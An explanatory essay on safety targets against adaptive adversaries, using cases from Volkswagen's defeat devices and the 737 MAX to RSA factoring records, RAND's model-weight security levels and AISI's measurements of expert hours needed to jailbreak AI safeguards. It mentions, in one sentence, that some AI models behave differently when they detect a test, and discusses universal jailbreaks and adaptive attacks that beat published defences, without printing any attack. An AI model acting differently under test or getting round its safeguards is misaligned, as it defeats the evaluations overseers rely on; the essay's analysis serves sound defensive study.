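In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the company had admitted installing illegal software in nearly half a million diesel cars. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

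Volkswagen's software detected a pollution test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car on laboratory rollers can follow a standard pattern of speeds for many minutes while the steering wheel hardly moves, which rarely happens on a road.

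Suppose one car in ten has such software and emits 40 times the limit on the road, while the other nine are exactly at the limit. In the laboratory every car passes. On the road the average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9

times the limit. Testing more cars in the same laboratory would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance reported in *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Unpredictable checks work for much the same reason as random harbour patrols.

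Volkswagen was the reacting party here, having decided in advance how its cars would respond to a test. Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so in their case the tested system is itself a reacting party.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

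The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic did not apply here, because Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as less severe than catastrophic. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

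Since the FAA does not ask for numerical estimates of pilot error, the analysis assumed that the pilots would cope. This assumption determined which rules the sensor had to meet.

Boeing had a commercial interest in that assumption. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

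This doesn't prove that the engineers who classified the failure acted in bad faith. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while American flying became much safer. But although the sensor would have failed just as often whoever certified the aircraft, someone with nothing to gain might have classified the failure differently. Boeing's redesigned software compares readings from both sensors, so its safety depends much less on how quickly pilots react.

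### Drift under cost pressure

An organisation can also become dangerous without deceiving anyone. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (not the Norman Rasmussen who led the American reactor study) explained this by picturing everyday work as movement within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and accident. As managers steer away from bankruptcy and workers steer away from overload, both tend to drift towards the accident boundary because it is the hardest to see.

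Extra safeguards can make it harder still. If a plant has three layers of protection, a worker who skips one saves time and sees no harm. At Bhopal, managers had shut down the refrigeration unit months before the disaster, the scrubber was on standby, and the flare was out of service for maintenance. Rasmussen argued that Bhopal and several other well-known accidents resulted from this kind of drift under competitive pressure rather than from independent failures that happened to coincide.

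Suppose each of three safeguards is out of service 1% of the time in a normal year, independently of the others. The chance that all three are out at once is one in a million. But in one year out of ten money is short, and each safeguard is out half the time. The chance in such a year is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the average over ten years is about 1.25%. An engineer with only the ten-year totals would find each safeguard out 5.9% of the time. Multiplying the three figures would give a chance of about 1 in 4,900 that all three are out, which is about sixty times too low.

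Rasmussen's account is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Almost any disaster can look like drift in hindsight, and his diagram has no scale to show a manager how close the boundary is. Managers can still use the account to decide what to monitor, such as overdue maintenance and the hours when several safeguards are out of service at once.

### Reinforced cockpit doors

After the attacks of September 2001, aviation authorities required airliners to have reinforced cockpit doors that pilots can lock from the inside. Crew outside can enter an emergency code, which opens the door after a delay unless someone in the cockpit denies entry. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

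The door worked as designed. Pilots can refuse the entry code because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal it. Any code that could have opened the door despite the co-pilot's refusal would also have been useful to that hijacker. The design therefore reduces the danger from an attacker in the cabin but increases the danger from one in the cockpit, and a stronger lock or thicker door cannot change this.

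The authorities had some warning before the Germanwings crash, because in November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out the co-pilot and crashed the plane, killing 33 people. After Germanwings, European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, as US airlines already did, but in 2016 they let airlines choose other measures. A second person might stop a suicidal pilot, but crews then have to open the door more often to change places, which gives a hijacker more chances to get in.

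Nobody has repeated the attacks of September 11, 2001, and reinforced cockpit doors may be much of the reason. But passengers who expect hijackers to kill them are also more likely to fight back, so the absence of repeat attacks does not show how much the doors contributed.

### Bacteria that adapt without choosing

Antibiotic resistance is a hazard that changes in response to the safeguard, though it is not strictly a strategic risk because bacteria make no choices. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in a million resists a drug. The drug kills all but 1,000. If the patient's immune system does not destroy those, they can multiply back to a billion, and the drug no longer works.

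A second drug, which a different one in a million resist, helps a great deal if the doctor gives both together. The expected number of bacteria that resist both is

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.000001 = 0.001.

If the doctor waits until the first drug has failed, all billion bacteria resist it, and about 1,000 of them also resist the second. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. Multiplying the odds of resistance to each drug assumes that the two kinds of resistance are independent, but some bacteria carry genes for both on one small loop of DNA and pass it to others. The loop can defeat both drugs at once, just as the failure of a shared power supply can disable two shutdown channels.

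At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from under a fifth in 1946 to more than half in 1948. An earlier clinical trial could have measured penicillin's cure rate correctly and still been a poor guide to its later cure rate, because doctors' use of the drug was changing which bacteria survived. Although bacteria don't act strategically, the use of penicillin is a strategic matter because each patient benefits from the drug they take, while everyone shares the harm from resistance.

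### Buses with no cash to steal

Designers can greatly reduce some strategic risks by removing what attackers want. *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers* reports that robberies and assaults of American bus drivers increased fivefold between 1963 and 1968, and compares alarms, photography and exact fares as remedies. Alarms and cameras help only if robbers fear arrest. Exact fares come close to eliminating the hazard, because passengers put the right money into a locked safe and the driver carries no change, so there is little to steal.

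New York's buses adopted exact fares in August 1969. *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime* (Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson, 1974) found that bus robberies had risen to 67 a month in the months before the change, and that there were never more than seven a month afterwards. It also cites a study of 15 cities in which monthly bus robberies fell by 98% on average.

The city had tried a different approach on the subway in 1965, when it nearly tripled the transit police and put an officer on almost every train at night. Serious crime at night fell by about two thirds, at a cost of roughly $35,000 per crime prevented. Daytime crime also fell for about eight months, although daytime patrols had not changed. Chaiken and colleagues call this a "phantom effect" and think it lasted until robbers learned the details of the new patrols.

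Exact fares may have sent some robbers to the subway, where the growth in robberies rose from 46% to 92% a year. Chaiken and colleagues found that subway robberies had followed a trend of about 56% growth a year since 1965, apart from a dip while bus robberies were common. When the buses stopped carrying cash, subway robberies returned to that trend but did not rise above it. Some robbers had probably moved from the subway to the buses and then back. Exact fares probably also prevented some robberies altogether, since bus and subway robberies together had been above the trend during the dip.

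Santiago, in Chile, changed how it paid its drivers before it removed the cash, which helps to separate the two effects. Drivers had earned a share of the fares, so a robbery cost them their own money. From October 2005 new bus companies began paying fixed salaries, although passengers still paid in cash. In February 2007 the city replaced cash with a payment card. Domínguez (2020), in *How Potential Offenders and Victims Interact*, estimated the effect on cash robberies, here with the level before the reform set to 100:

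| Period | Drivers' pay | Cash on buses | Cash robberies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2005 | share of fares | yes | 100 |
| October 2005 to February 2007 | moving to fixed salaries | yes | 250 |
| After February 2007 | fixed salary | no | 40 |

The old pay system had evidently protected the cash, though it wasn't designed to. Once drivers had fixed salaries, they had less reason to resist, and robberies rose by 150%, although a smaller share involved guns. Robberies then fell by 84% from that peak after the cash was removed, even though drivers still had fixed salaries. New routes and a smaller bus fleet arrived at the same time as the card, so the card may not explain the whole drop. Domínguez found no consistent sign that robbers had moved to the streets, but could not rule it out.

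### Programming languages that prevent a kind of bug

In languages such as C and C++, a programming mistake can let a program write outside the memory meant for it, and an attacker who finds the mistake can sometimes take over the program. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these mistakes. Its compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects much of the dangerous code, and automatic checks catch more while the program runs.

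Google now writes much of the new code for its Android phone system in memory-safe languages. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, according to the security company ThreatDown. The number of these bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall simply because other bugs became more common. Vander Stoep (2025) reported for Google in *Rust in Android* that the share was below 20% by 2025.

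Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In roughly five million lines of Rust, Google had found one, which it fixed before release. One bug is weak evidence for a rate, but if the true rate were one per million lines, a thousandth of the rate for C and C++, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding one or none. The difference may shrink as attackers spend more time on the newer Rust code.

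About 4% of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler cannot check. The one bug was in such a section. Another safeguard, in the software that hands out memory, would have kept attackers from exploiting it.

Rust may also hold up well under the cost pressure that Rasmussen described. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that programmers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. If this holds elsewhere, a team in a hurry has a reason to choose the safer language. Google's programmers may have used Rust first where it suited the work best, which would overstate its advantage.

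### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Fixing bugs one at a time is slow. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had helped to find in open-source software, and it knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Attackers can use AI to search the same code, so there is a strong case for ruling out whole classes of bug in advance.

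Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of strange inputs to see if it crashes. Claude proved that the test programs would finish without a crash or memory error on every input under 64 megabytes. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so users do not have to trust Claude's reasoning.

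Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes limits to the proofs. The proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, with each program running as a single thread on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most phones and laptops use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. The proofs also do not rule out bugs that don't cause crashes, such as one that makes a program accept every password.

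*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Claude helped to test a program that had been proved correct in the language Lean. The program's own code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the tests found two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified".

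If its assumptions are true, a proof holds no matter how skilled the attacker is, even if the attacker has read it. But an attacker who reads it learns which parts of the system it leaves out.

### Three questions for sorting a risk

These cases suggest three questions to ask about a risk:

1. Would its frequency change if the design were published?
2. Does the option that the design blocks have a close substitute?
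3. Does the guarantee depend on anyone's incentives?

For a fatigue crack in a wing, the answer to the first two questions is "no", and the answer to the third is also "no" as long as somebody inspects the wing honestly. An ordinary probability target therefore suits this risk well. The more questions have the answer "yes", the less useful a past failure rate is.

Publishing how a safeguard works can make a risk larger or smaller. Volkswagen could defeat the emissions test because it knew the procedure in detail, and the phantom effect on the New York subway lasted only while robbers did not know about the patrols. But exact fares on buses deter robbery better if every robber knows about them, so a bus company should put up a sign. An inspector's commitment also has to be public to deter anyone. Publication does not affect bacteria, so the question for them is whether the harm would become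 more or less frequent once the safeguard was widely used.

Whether an attacker has a close substitute depends partly on whose losses count. A bus company can count a 98% fall in robberies as a success even if some of the robbers have moved to the subway, but a city that runs both has to include robberies on both. Similarly, a software company should not assume that cutting memory bugs cuts break-ins by the same proportion, because an attacker can steal a password instead.

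Incentives are the easiest of the three to overlook because the people involved may not be attackers. In Santiago they were bus drivers, at Bhopal managers trying to save money, and at Boeing employees who helped certify their own company's aircraft. Even a machine-checked proof depends on incentives if the manufacturer chooses which property to prove.

In most systems, the answers differ from part to part, so it is better to ask the questions about each part separately. On the 737 MAX, an engineer could reasonably use past records to estimate how often the sensor would fail. Estimating how quickly pilots would react required experiments with pilots who did not know what was coming. The judgment of how severe the failure would be needed a reviewer who had nothing to gain from the answer.

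## Can a target be set by how much effort an attack takes?

A failure rate is little help when attackers can study a design and change their plans. A designer can still estimate how much time, money or computing an attack would take, and set a target for that. This doesn't require guessing who will attack or how often. One such target is the rule that a building must survive a bomb of a stated size, and safe makers have long used another.

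### Minutes of work on a safe

American burglary-resistant safes carry ratings such as TL-15 and TL-30. "TL" stands for tool, and the number is how many minutes the safe must resist attack. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes the TL-30 test, in which two testers may use tools including power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real break-in would take longer.

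The rating covers only the surfaces that the testers attacked. Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), testers attack a TL-30 safe at the door and front face, and a TL-30X6 safe at the body as well. A TL-30 rating therefore doesn't measure how long the safe would resist a burglar who can reach its back.

Half an hour of resistance is useful because burglars usually have a deadline. If an alarm brings guards within 20 minutes, a TL-30 safe should hold out until they arrive. The difference between 15 and 30 minutes hardly matters if a burglar has the whole weekend in an empty building with no alarm, or can carry the safe home and work on it without a deadline.

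Attack tools also improve after a safe is built. A safe that resisted the saws of 1985 for half an hour may not resist a modern battery-powered grinder for as long, even though it is still labeled TL-30.

### Bits of security

Cryptographers rate encryption by the computation needed to break it. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second would need about seven months to go through 2⁶⁴ keys, and about 38,000 years for 2⁸⁰.

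RSA, a method that protects websites and software updates, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number. An RSA key's size is the length of that large number in binary digits. This size is much bigger than the key's security rating, because factoring the number is far quicker than trying every possible answer.

Researchers test RSA by factoring challenge numbers of increasing size. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020. In September 2026 it fell twice in 16 days. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit one on 19 September with the help of Claude, as Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, records. *New RSA number factored* puts the 862-bit number at about 74 bits of security. The usual formula for the best general factoring method gives these figures for other sizes:

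| RSA key | Publicly factored | Bits of security | Work, with the 896-bit number as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 2020 | 72 | 0.15 |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 74 | 0.4 |
| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 75 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | no | 80 | 30 |
| 2,048 bits | no | 110 | 35 billion |

The two new records were a modest advance in computation, since the 896-bit number takes less than seven times as much as the 829-bit one. The bigger change was in who could do it. The 2020 computation took a team of researchers a few months, while Weis used idle graphics processors (GPUs) (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously.

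At that rate, breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years. An organisation with 10,000 suitable GPUs could finish in about a month, if the later stages of the calculation can be spread over all of them. Breaking a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about a trillion GPU-years.

Nadia Heninger, a member of the 2020 team, explains in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that researchers need regular records to update their advice on key sizes. But these records include only published results, and an intelligence agency that had factored a 1,024-bit key would have good reason to keep it secret.

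### When somebody finds a cheaper attack

A rating falls fairly predictably as computers get faster, but a better method of attack can lower it suddenly. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had reduced the effort needed to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and had found a way to factor keys of that size with less effort. The rating of 30 in the table may therefore already be too high. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

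A few weeks later the NSA (the American codebreaking agency) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI then said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these had always existed in the underlying mathematics. Neither company published its methods.

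So an attack had always taken less effort than the rating implied. A figure for bits of security measures the effort of the easiest published attack, and nobody can prove that an easier one does not exist. The same is true of a safe's rating, though the two people testing a safe have probably explored more of the possible attacks on it than mathematicians have on a cipher.

Failed attacks are therefore part of the evidence, provided that people know how hard the attackers tried. A group of cryptographers makes this point in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Lattices are the basis of some newer "post-quantum" systems, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Claude found a new quantum attack on one kind of lattice. Against the systems in use, it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than older attacks need, but it suggests that making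 those systems larger would add less security than people had thought. Anthropic found no better attack on another kind of lattice, and CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence in favour of that kind. It asked AI companies to report which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. It also advised designers to make encryption schemes easy to replace.

Replacing an encryption scheme does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Suppose a company sends a partner a design that must stay secret for ten years. If breaking the encryption costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every two years, an eavesdropper who keeps a copy will be able to break it for about $31 million when the ten years are up. The company should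 compare that figure, rather than the billion, with what the design is worth to a rival.

### A defined attacker

The numerical goals of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leave out sabotage. The NRC deals with that risk through a design basis threat, a description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. The target is a list of people and equipment rather than a number of minutes or computing steps. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may work in several teams, and may have a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret so that nobody can plan to exceed them.

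The test is a mock battle held at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. A team playing the attackers, armed with weapons that fire laser beams instead of bullets, tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core. The plant's guards have to stop them. Walls and locked doors are useful because they give the guards time, much as a safe does.

A design basis threat goes out of date when real attackers do something it leaves out. In February 1993 a man drove a station wagon through a gate at Three Mile Island and into the turbine building, and later that month terrorists exploded a van bomb under the World Trade Center. The NRC added vehicle bombs the following year. It strengthened the design basis threat again after September 2001 and added cyberattacks in 2007, but it did not require guards to be able to stop an airliner.

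That last decision shows a weakness in the method. The NRC considers what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, so its description of the attacker depends partly on the defence. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NRC for removing some weapons from a draft after the industry objected, because this made it look as if the NRC had defined the threat partly by what was feasible to defend against. Limiting what private guards must face is defensible if soldiers or police will deal with anything worse. But a plant that passes has shown only that it can beat the attackers the NRC describes, so someone must still be responsible for dealing with others.

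### Security levels for AI model weights

RAND applied the same idea to AI in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's monitoring and can train away its safeguards. RAND describes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker:

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
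|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | an amateur | 1 | several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | a professional after easy targets | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | a criminal gang, or an insider | 10 | several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | a leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | a top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

Some AI developers cite these levels in their safety policies. Levels 1 to 3 are fairly easy to test, because a company can hire ten good hackers for a few months and see whether they get in. Nobody can hire a foreign intelligence service working at full strength, so for the higher levels RAND has to rely on lists of recommended defences and expert judgement about what those defences would stop. In 2024 it judged that level 5 was not yet feasible and would need help from governments.

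The table will also become outdated, because it measures effort by the number of people involved. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months. It also found that recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, perform about as well on such tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a program can do much of the work of ten professionals, an attacker with a level 2 budget may be able to mount a level 3 attack. A developer that met level 3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since may no longer meet it.

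### When does an attack pay?

None of these ratings shows how much effort is enough. For an attacker who wants money, the break-even rule is that an attack pays when

p × G > C,

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain and C is the cost of trying. Insurers apply something like this rule when they require a rated safe for certain levels of cover.

Suppose breaking into an account at a payment service takes $50,000 of work, and the account holds $200. Even if success were certain, a thief would lose $49,800. But if 1,000 such accounts share the flaw and the thief can empty them all at no extra cost, the thief takes $200,000 and makes a profit of $150,000. The thief breaks even at 250 accounts. A tester could correctly report that the login system takes $50,000 to defeat in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't show whether an attack would be profitable.

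Besides making the login harder to defeat, the service could reduce the thief's gain. If it ran five login systems with no flaw in common, each protecting 200 accounts, a thief would spend $50,000 to steal $40,000. Detecting the theft quickly would also help. If the thief can empty 50 accounts a day and the service fixes the flaw after four days, the gain is again $40,000. A target that covered only the effort of the first break-in would not reflect either measure.

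Uncertainty about success also helps the defender. If all 1,000 accounts are at stake but the attack has only a 20% chance of working, the expected gain is $40,000. That is less than the $50,000 cost of finding the flaw, so a thief who decides by expected gain would stay away. But a thief who has already found the flaw has already spent that money, and will go ahead if the expected gain exceeds the cost of carrying out the attack.

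The rule is much less useful if the attacker is not after money. Somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible will not stop because the attack would lose money. Their limits are skill, patience and budget, which is why RAND's table describes what attackers can spend and leaves out what they stand to gain.

### Hours to defeat an AI safeguard

AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, and often add separate programs that check for such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every request of a given kind. As with the flaw that 1,000 accounts share, an attacker has to do the work of finding it only once and can then reuse it.

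AISI measures how long its experts take to find a way past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that, of two models released six months apart, the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. AISI has still found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

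The protection is also uneven. Davies, who works at AISI, reported that experts needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. Once a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can work on a private copy, and the developer cannot cut off access to it or fix its flaws.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In Davies's comparison, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. It is therefore reasonable to set developers a target for how much effort an attack takes, since a company that misses it can usually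 do better by spending more.

Developers have run their own tests by offering prizes. In one Anthropic programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to win up to $15,000 by finding a universal jailbreak, and none succeeded. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a newer version of the system, which refused fewer harmless questions. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, in about 3,700 hours of combined effort.

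Most of the 3,700 hours came from people who failed to find a universal jailbreak, and participants spent 11 hours each on average, so the total does not show how long finding one takes. An expert who knows where to look may need far less time. The first programme's failure to produce one is decent evidence about people who would try for $15,000, but it is weaker than it seems because that prize was small and participants put in only about 16 hours each.

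Failed tests also give a minimum for the effort an attack takes, while successful ones give a maximum. If testers fail after 100 hours, people like them would need at least 100 hours to break the safeguard. If they succeed after 7 hours, 7 hours is enough, and the next person may be quicker. AISI's published times are mostly from successful attacks, so a developer should read them as the most that a comparable expert would need.

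Seven hours of expert time at, say, $200 an hour costs $1,400. That would deter someone who is curious but not a group that is serious about a biological weapon. As with a safe rated by the minutes it takes to break into, the hours give more protection if somebody is watching. A developer that notices repeated attempts and closes the account within an hour may stop an attacker who needs seven, unless the attacker can open another account and carry on.

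### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters the defence

Testing a safeguard against a stored list of known attacks is cheaper than paying experts to invent new ones. But the developer can also train the safeguard on that list, or on very similar attacks. Even without any intent to deceive, this can produce a safeguard that passes the test but fails against new attacks, much as Volkswagen's cars passed an emissions test whose procedure never changed but polluted more on the road.

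A safeguard can score well on a list of attacks and still take little effort to break. Suppose it blocks 99% of the attacks on the list, and each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. An attacker who makes 300 attempts then has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At one attempt a minute, that takes five hours. Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each refusal.

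Nasr, Carlini and colleagues measured the difference in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The earlier tests probably measured what they were meant to measure, but they left out the attacker's reaction, as did the first estimate for the warehouse vault.

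Tests with human experts are also limited, because the experts stop when the budget runs out. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers have something similar, hours of expert time are no longer the right measure of effort, and the developer needs to know what the computing costs. A rating from 2025 should therefore be reported with its date, the testers' skills and tools, and the point at which they stopped.

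### How many people will try?

The main objection to effort targets is that they ignore the number of attackers. Suppose a model's safeguards take seven hours to defeat, and one in 100 of the people who want to misuse the model has the skill and patience to do it. The safeguards meet a seven-hour target whether 100 people want to misuse the model or 100,000 do, but one person will probably get through in the first case and about 1,000 will in the second.

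The objection is stronger still if attackers share what they find. Once one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, the others can copy it, so an attack takes anyone only a few minutes until the developer fixes the flaw. What matters then is how much effort the most determined attacker who is willing to share will make, and a larger group is more likely to include someone that determined and willing to share.

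Cryptographers can mostly disregard the objection because their margins are so large. If a million attackers split the work of breaking a 128-bit system evenly, each still faces about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, so cryptographers don't need to know whether there are ten attackers or a million. An AI safeguard that takes seven hours to break has no such margin. A developer who adopts seven hours as a target still needs a rough idea of how many people would put in that time, which is part of the guess about attackers that the target was supposed to make unnecessary.

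## What should the target be when some harm will get through?

If enough people try to get past a safeguard, some of them will succeed. A safety target can allow for this by limiting how much harm they do and how long the harm lasts. Shops that accept cards already treat fraud this way, and few try to eliminate it.

### The best amount of fraud

In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022), Patrick McKenzie argued that a business should accept some payment fraud as a cost of trading, like rent. A shop that insisted on meeting every new customer in person would shut out most international fraud gangs, but also every honest customer who lives too far away to come in.

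Suppose a business that spends s million pounds a year on prevention still loses 10e^(−s) million to fraud. Each extra million then cuts the remaining fraud by about 63%. The total cost in millions is

T(s) = s + 10e^(−s).

Spending one more pound saves 10e^(−s) pounds of fraud. This is worth doing until the saving falls to one pound, so the total is lowest when

10e^(−s) = 1, which gives s = ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

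| Spending (£ million) | Fraud (£ million) | Total (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 4.6 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 6.9 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

At the optimum, £1 million of fraud remains. Cutting it to £100,000 would cost another £2.3 million and save only £900,000. British safety law rejects this ordinary cost-benefit test when lives are at stake, but here the loss is only money.

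The £1 million of remaining fraud depends on how well prevention works, not on how much fraud there would be without it. If fraud without prevention doubled to £20 million, the business should spend £3 million on prevention and would still lose £1 million. If fraudsters learned to evade the checks, so that losses followed 10e^(−s/2) instead, the best policy would be to spend £3.2 million and lose £2 million. The business therefore needs to know how much fraud remains after fraudsters have reacted to its checks, which last year's figures may not show.

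Profit margins also matter. Suppose a shop makes a profit of m pounds on a £100 sale and loses the other 100 − m pounds, the cost of the goods, if the buyer turns out to be a fraudster. If q is the chance of fraud, accepting the order pays when

(1 − q)m > q(100 − m), or q < m/100.

A software company with a 90% margin should accept an order that has an 80% chance of being fraudulent, while a shop that sells games consoles at a 5% margin should refuse one with a 6% chance. This calculation leaves out the fees that sellers pay on disputed payments, but it fits McKenzie's observation that software sellers tolerate far more fraud than sellers of expensive electronics.

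Refusing an honest customer can lose a shop more than one sale. Signifyd, which sells fraud prevention, found that 27% of a retailer's loyal customers never came back after the retailer wrongly declined an order. Signifyd has an interest in making such mistakes look expensive. These mistakes are also hard to count, because a shop that refuses an order rarely finds out whether the buyer was honest.

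Fraud is a small share of card spending. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put worldwide card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024, or 6.4 cents per $100, down from 6.6 cents in 2023. Fraud rates vary widely around that average. AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* found that overseas online merchants took 3% of Australian card spending but accounted for 52% of the fraud on Australian cards.

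Fraudsters have also changed their methods, and increasingly trick people into making the payment themselves. Strong authentication, which makes customers prove their identity in more than one way, still works against the frauds it was designed to stop. The European Banking Authority reported that fraud across all types of payment in the European Economic Area stayed at about 0.002% of the total value in 2024 (EBA (2025)).

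A business can safely choose how much fraud to tolerate only if it bears the loss. McKenzie explains that the merchant usually bears the loss from stolen card numbers. But with identity theft, companies can "spend other people's risk budgets" by skimping on checks that would mainly protect somebody else.

### How long can a bank be down?

British financial regulators apply similar reasoning to disruption but measure the harm mainly in time. Their operational resilience rules took effect on 31 March 2022 and gave firms three years to complete the required mapping and testing, according to HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*.

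A firm starts by identifying its important business services, which are those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each one it sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. The firm then maps what the service depends on and tests whether the service could stay within its tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption.

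Suppose a bank decides that its customers can manage for 48 hours without being able to make payments. In a test, ransomware locks its main data centre. Staff need 12 hours to work out what has happened and 60 hours to rebuild the system from backups, so payments are down for 72 hours and the bank fails the test. Arguing that such an attack is unlikely would not change the result, but the bank could pass by keeping a standby system that starts within 30 hours, even if it does not know who might attack.

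Deciding what counts as "plausible" still involves some judgement about probability, and an attacker may do something the bank did not think plausible enough to test. Attackers also have a reason to destroy the backups first, so a bank whose test assumes the backups survive could badly underestimate how long it would be down.

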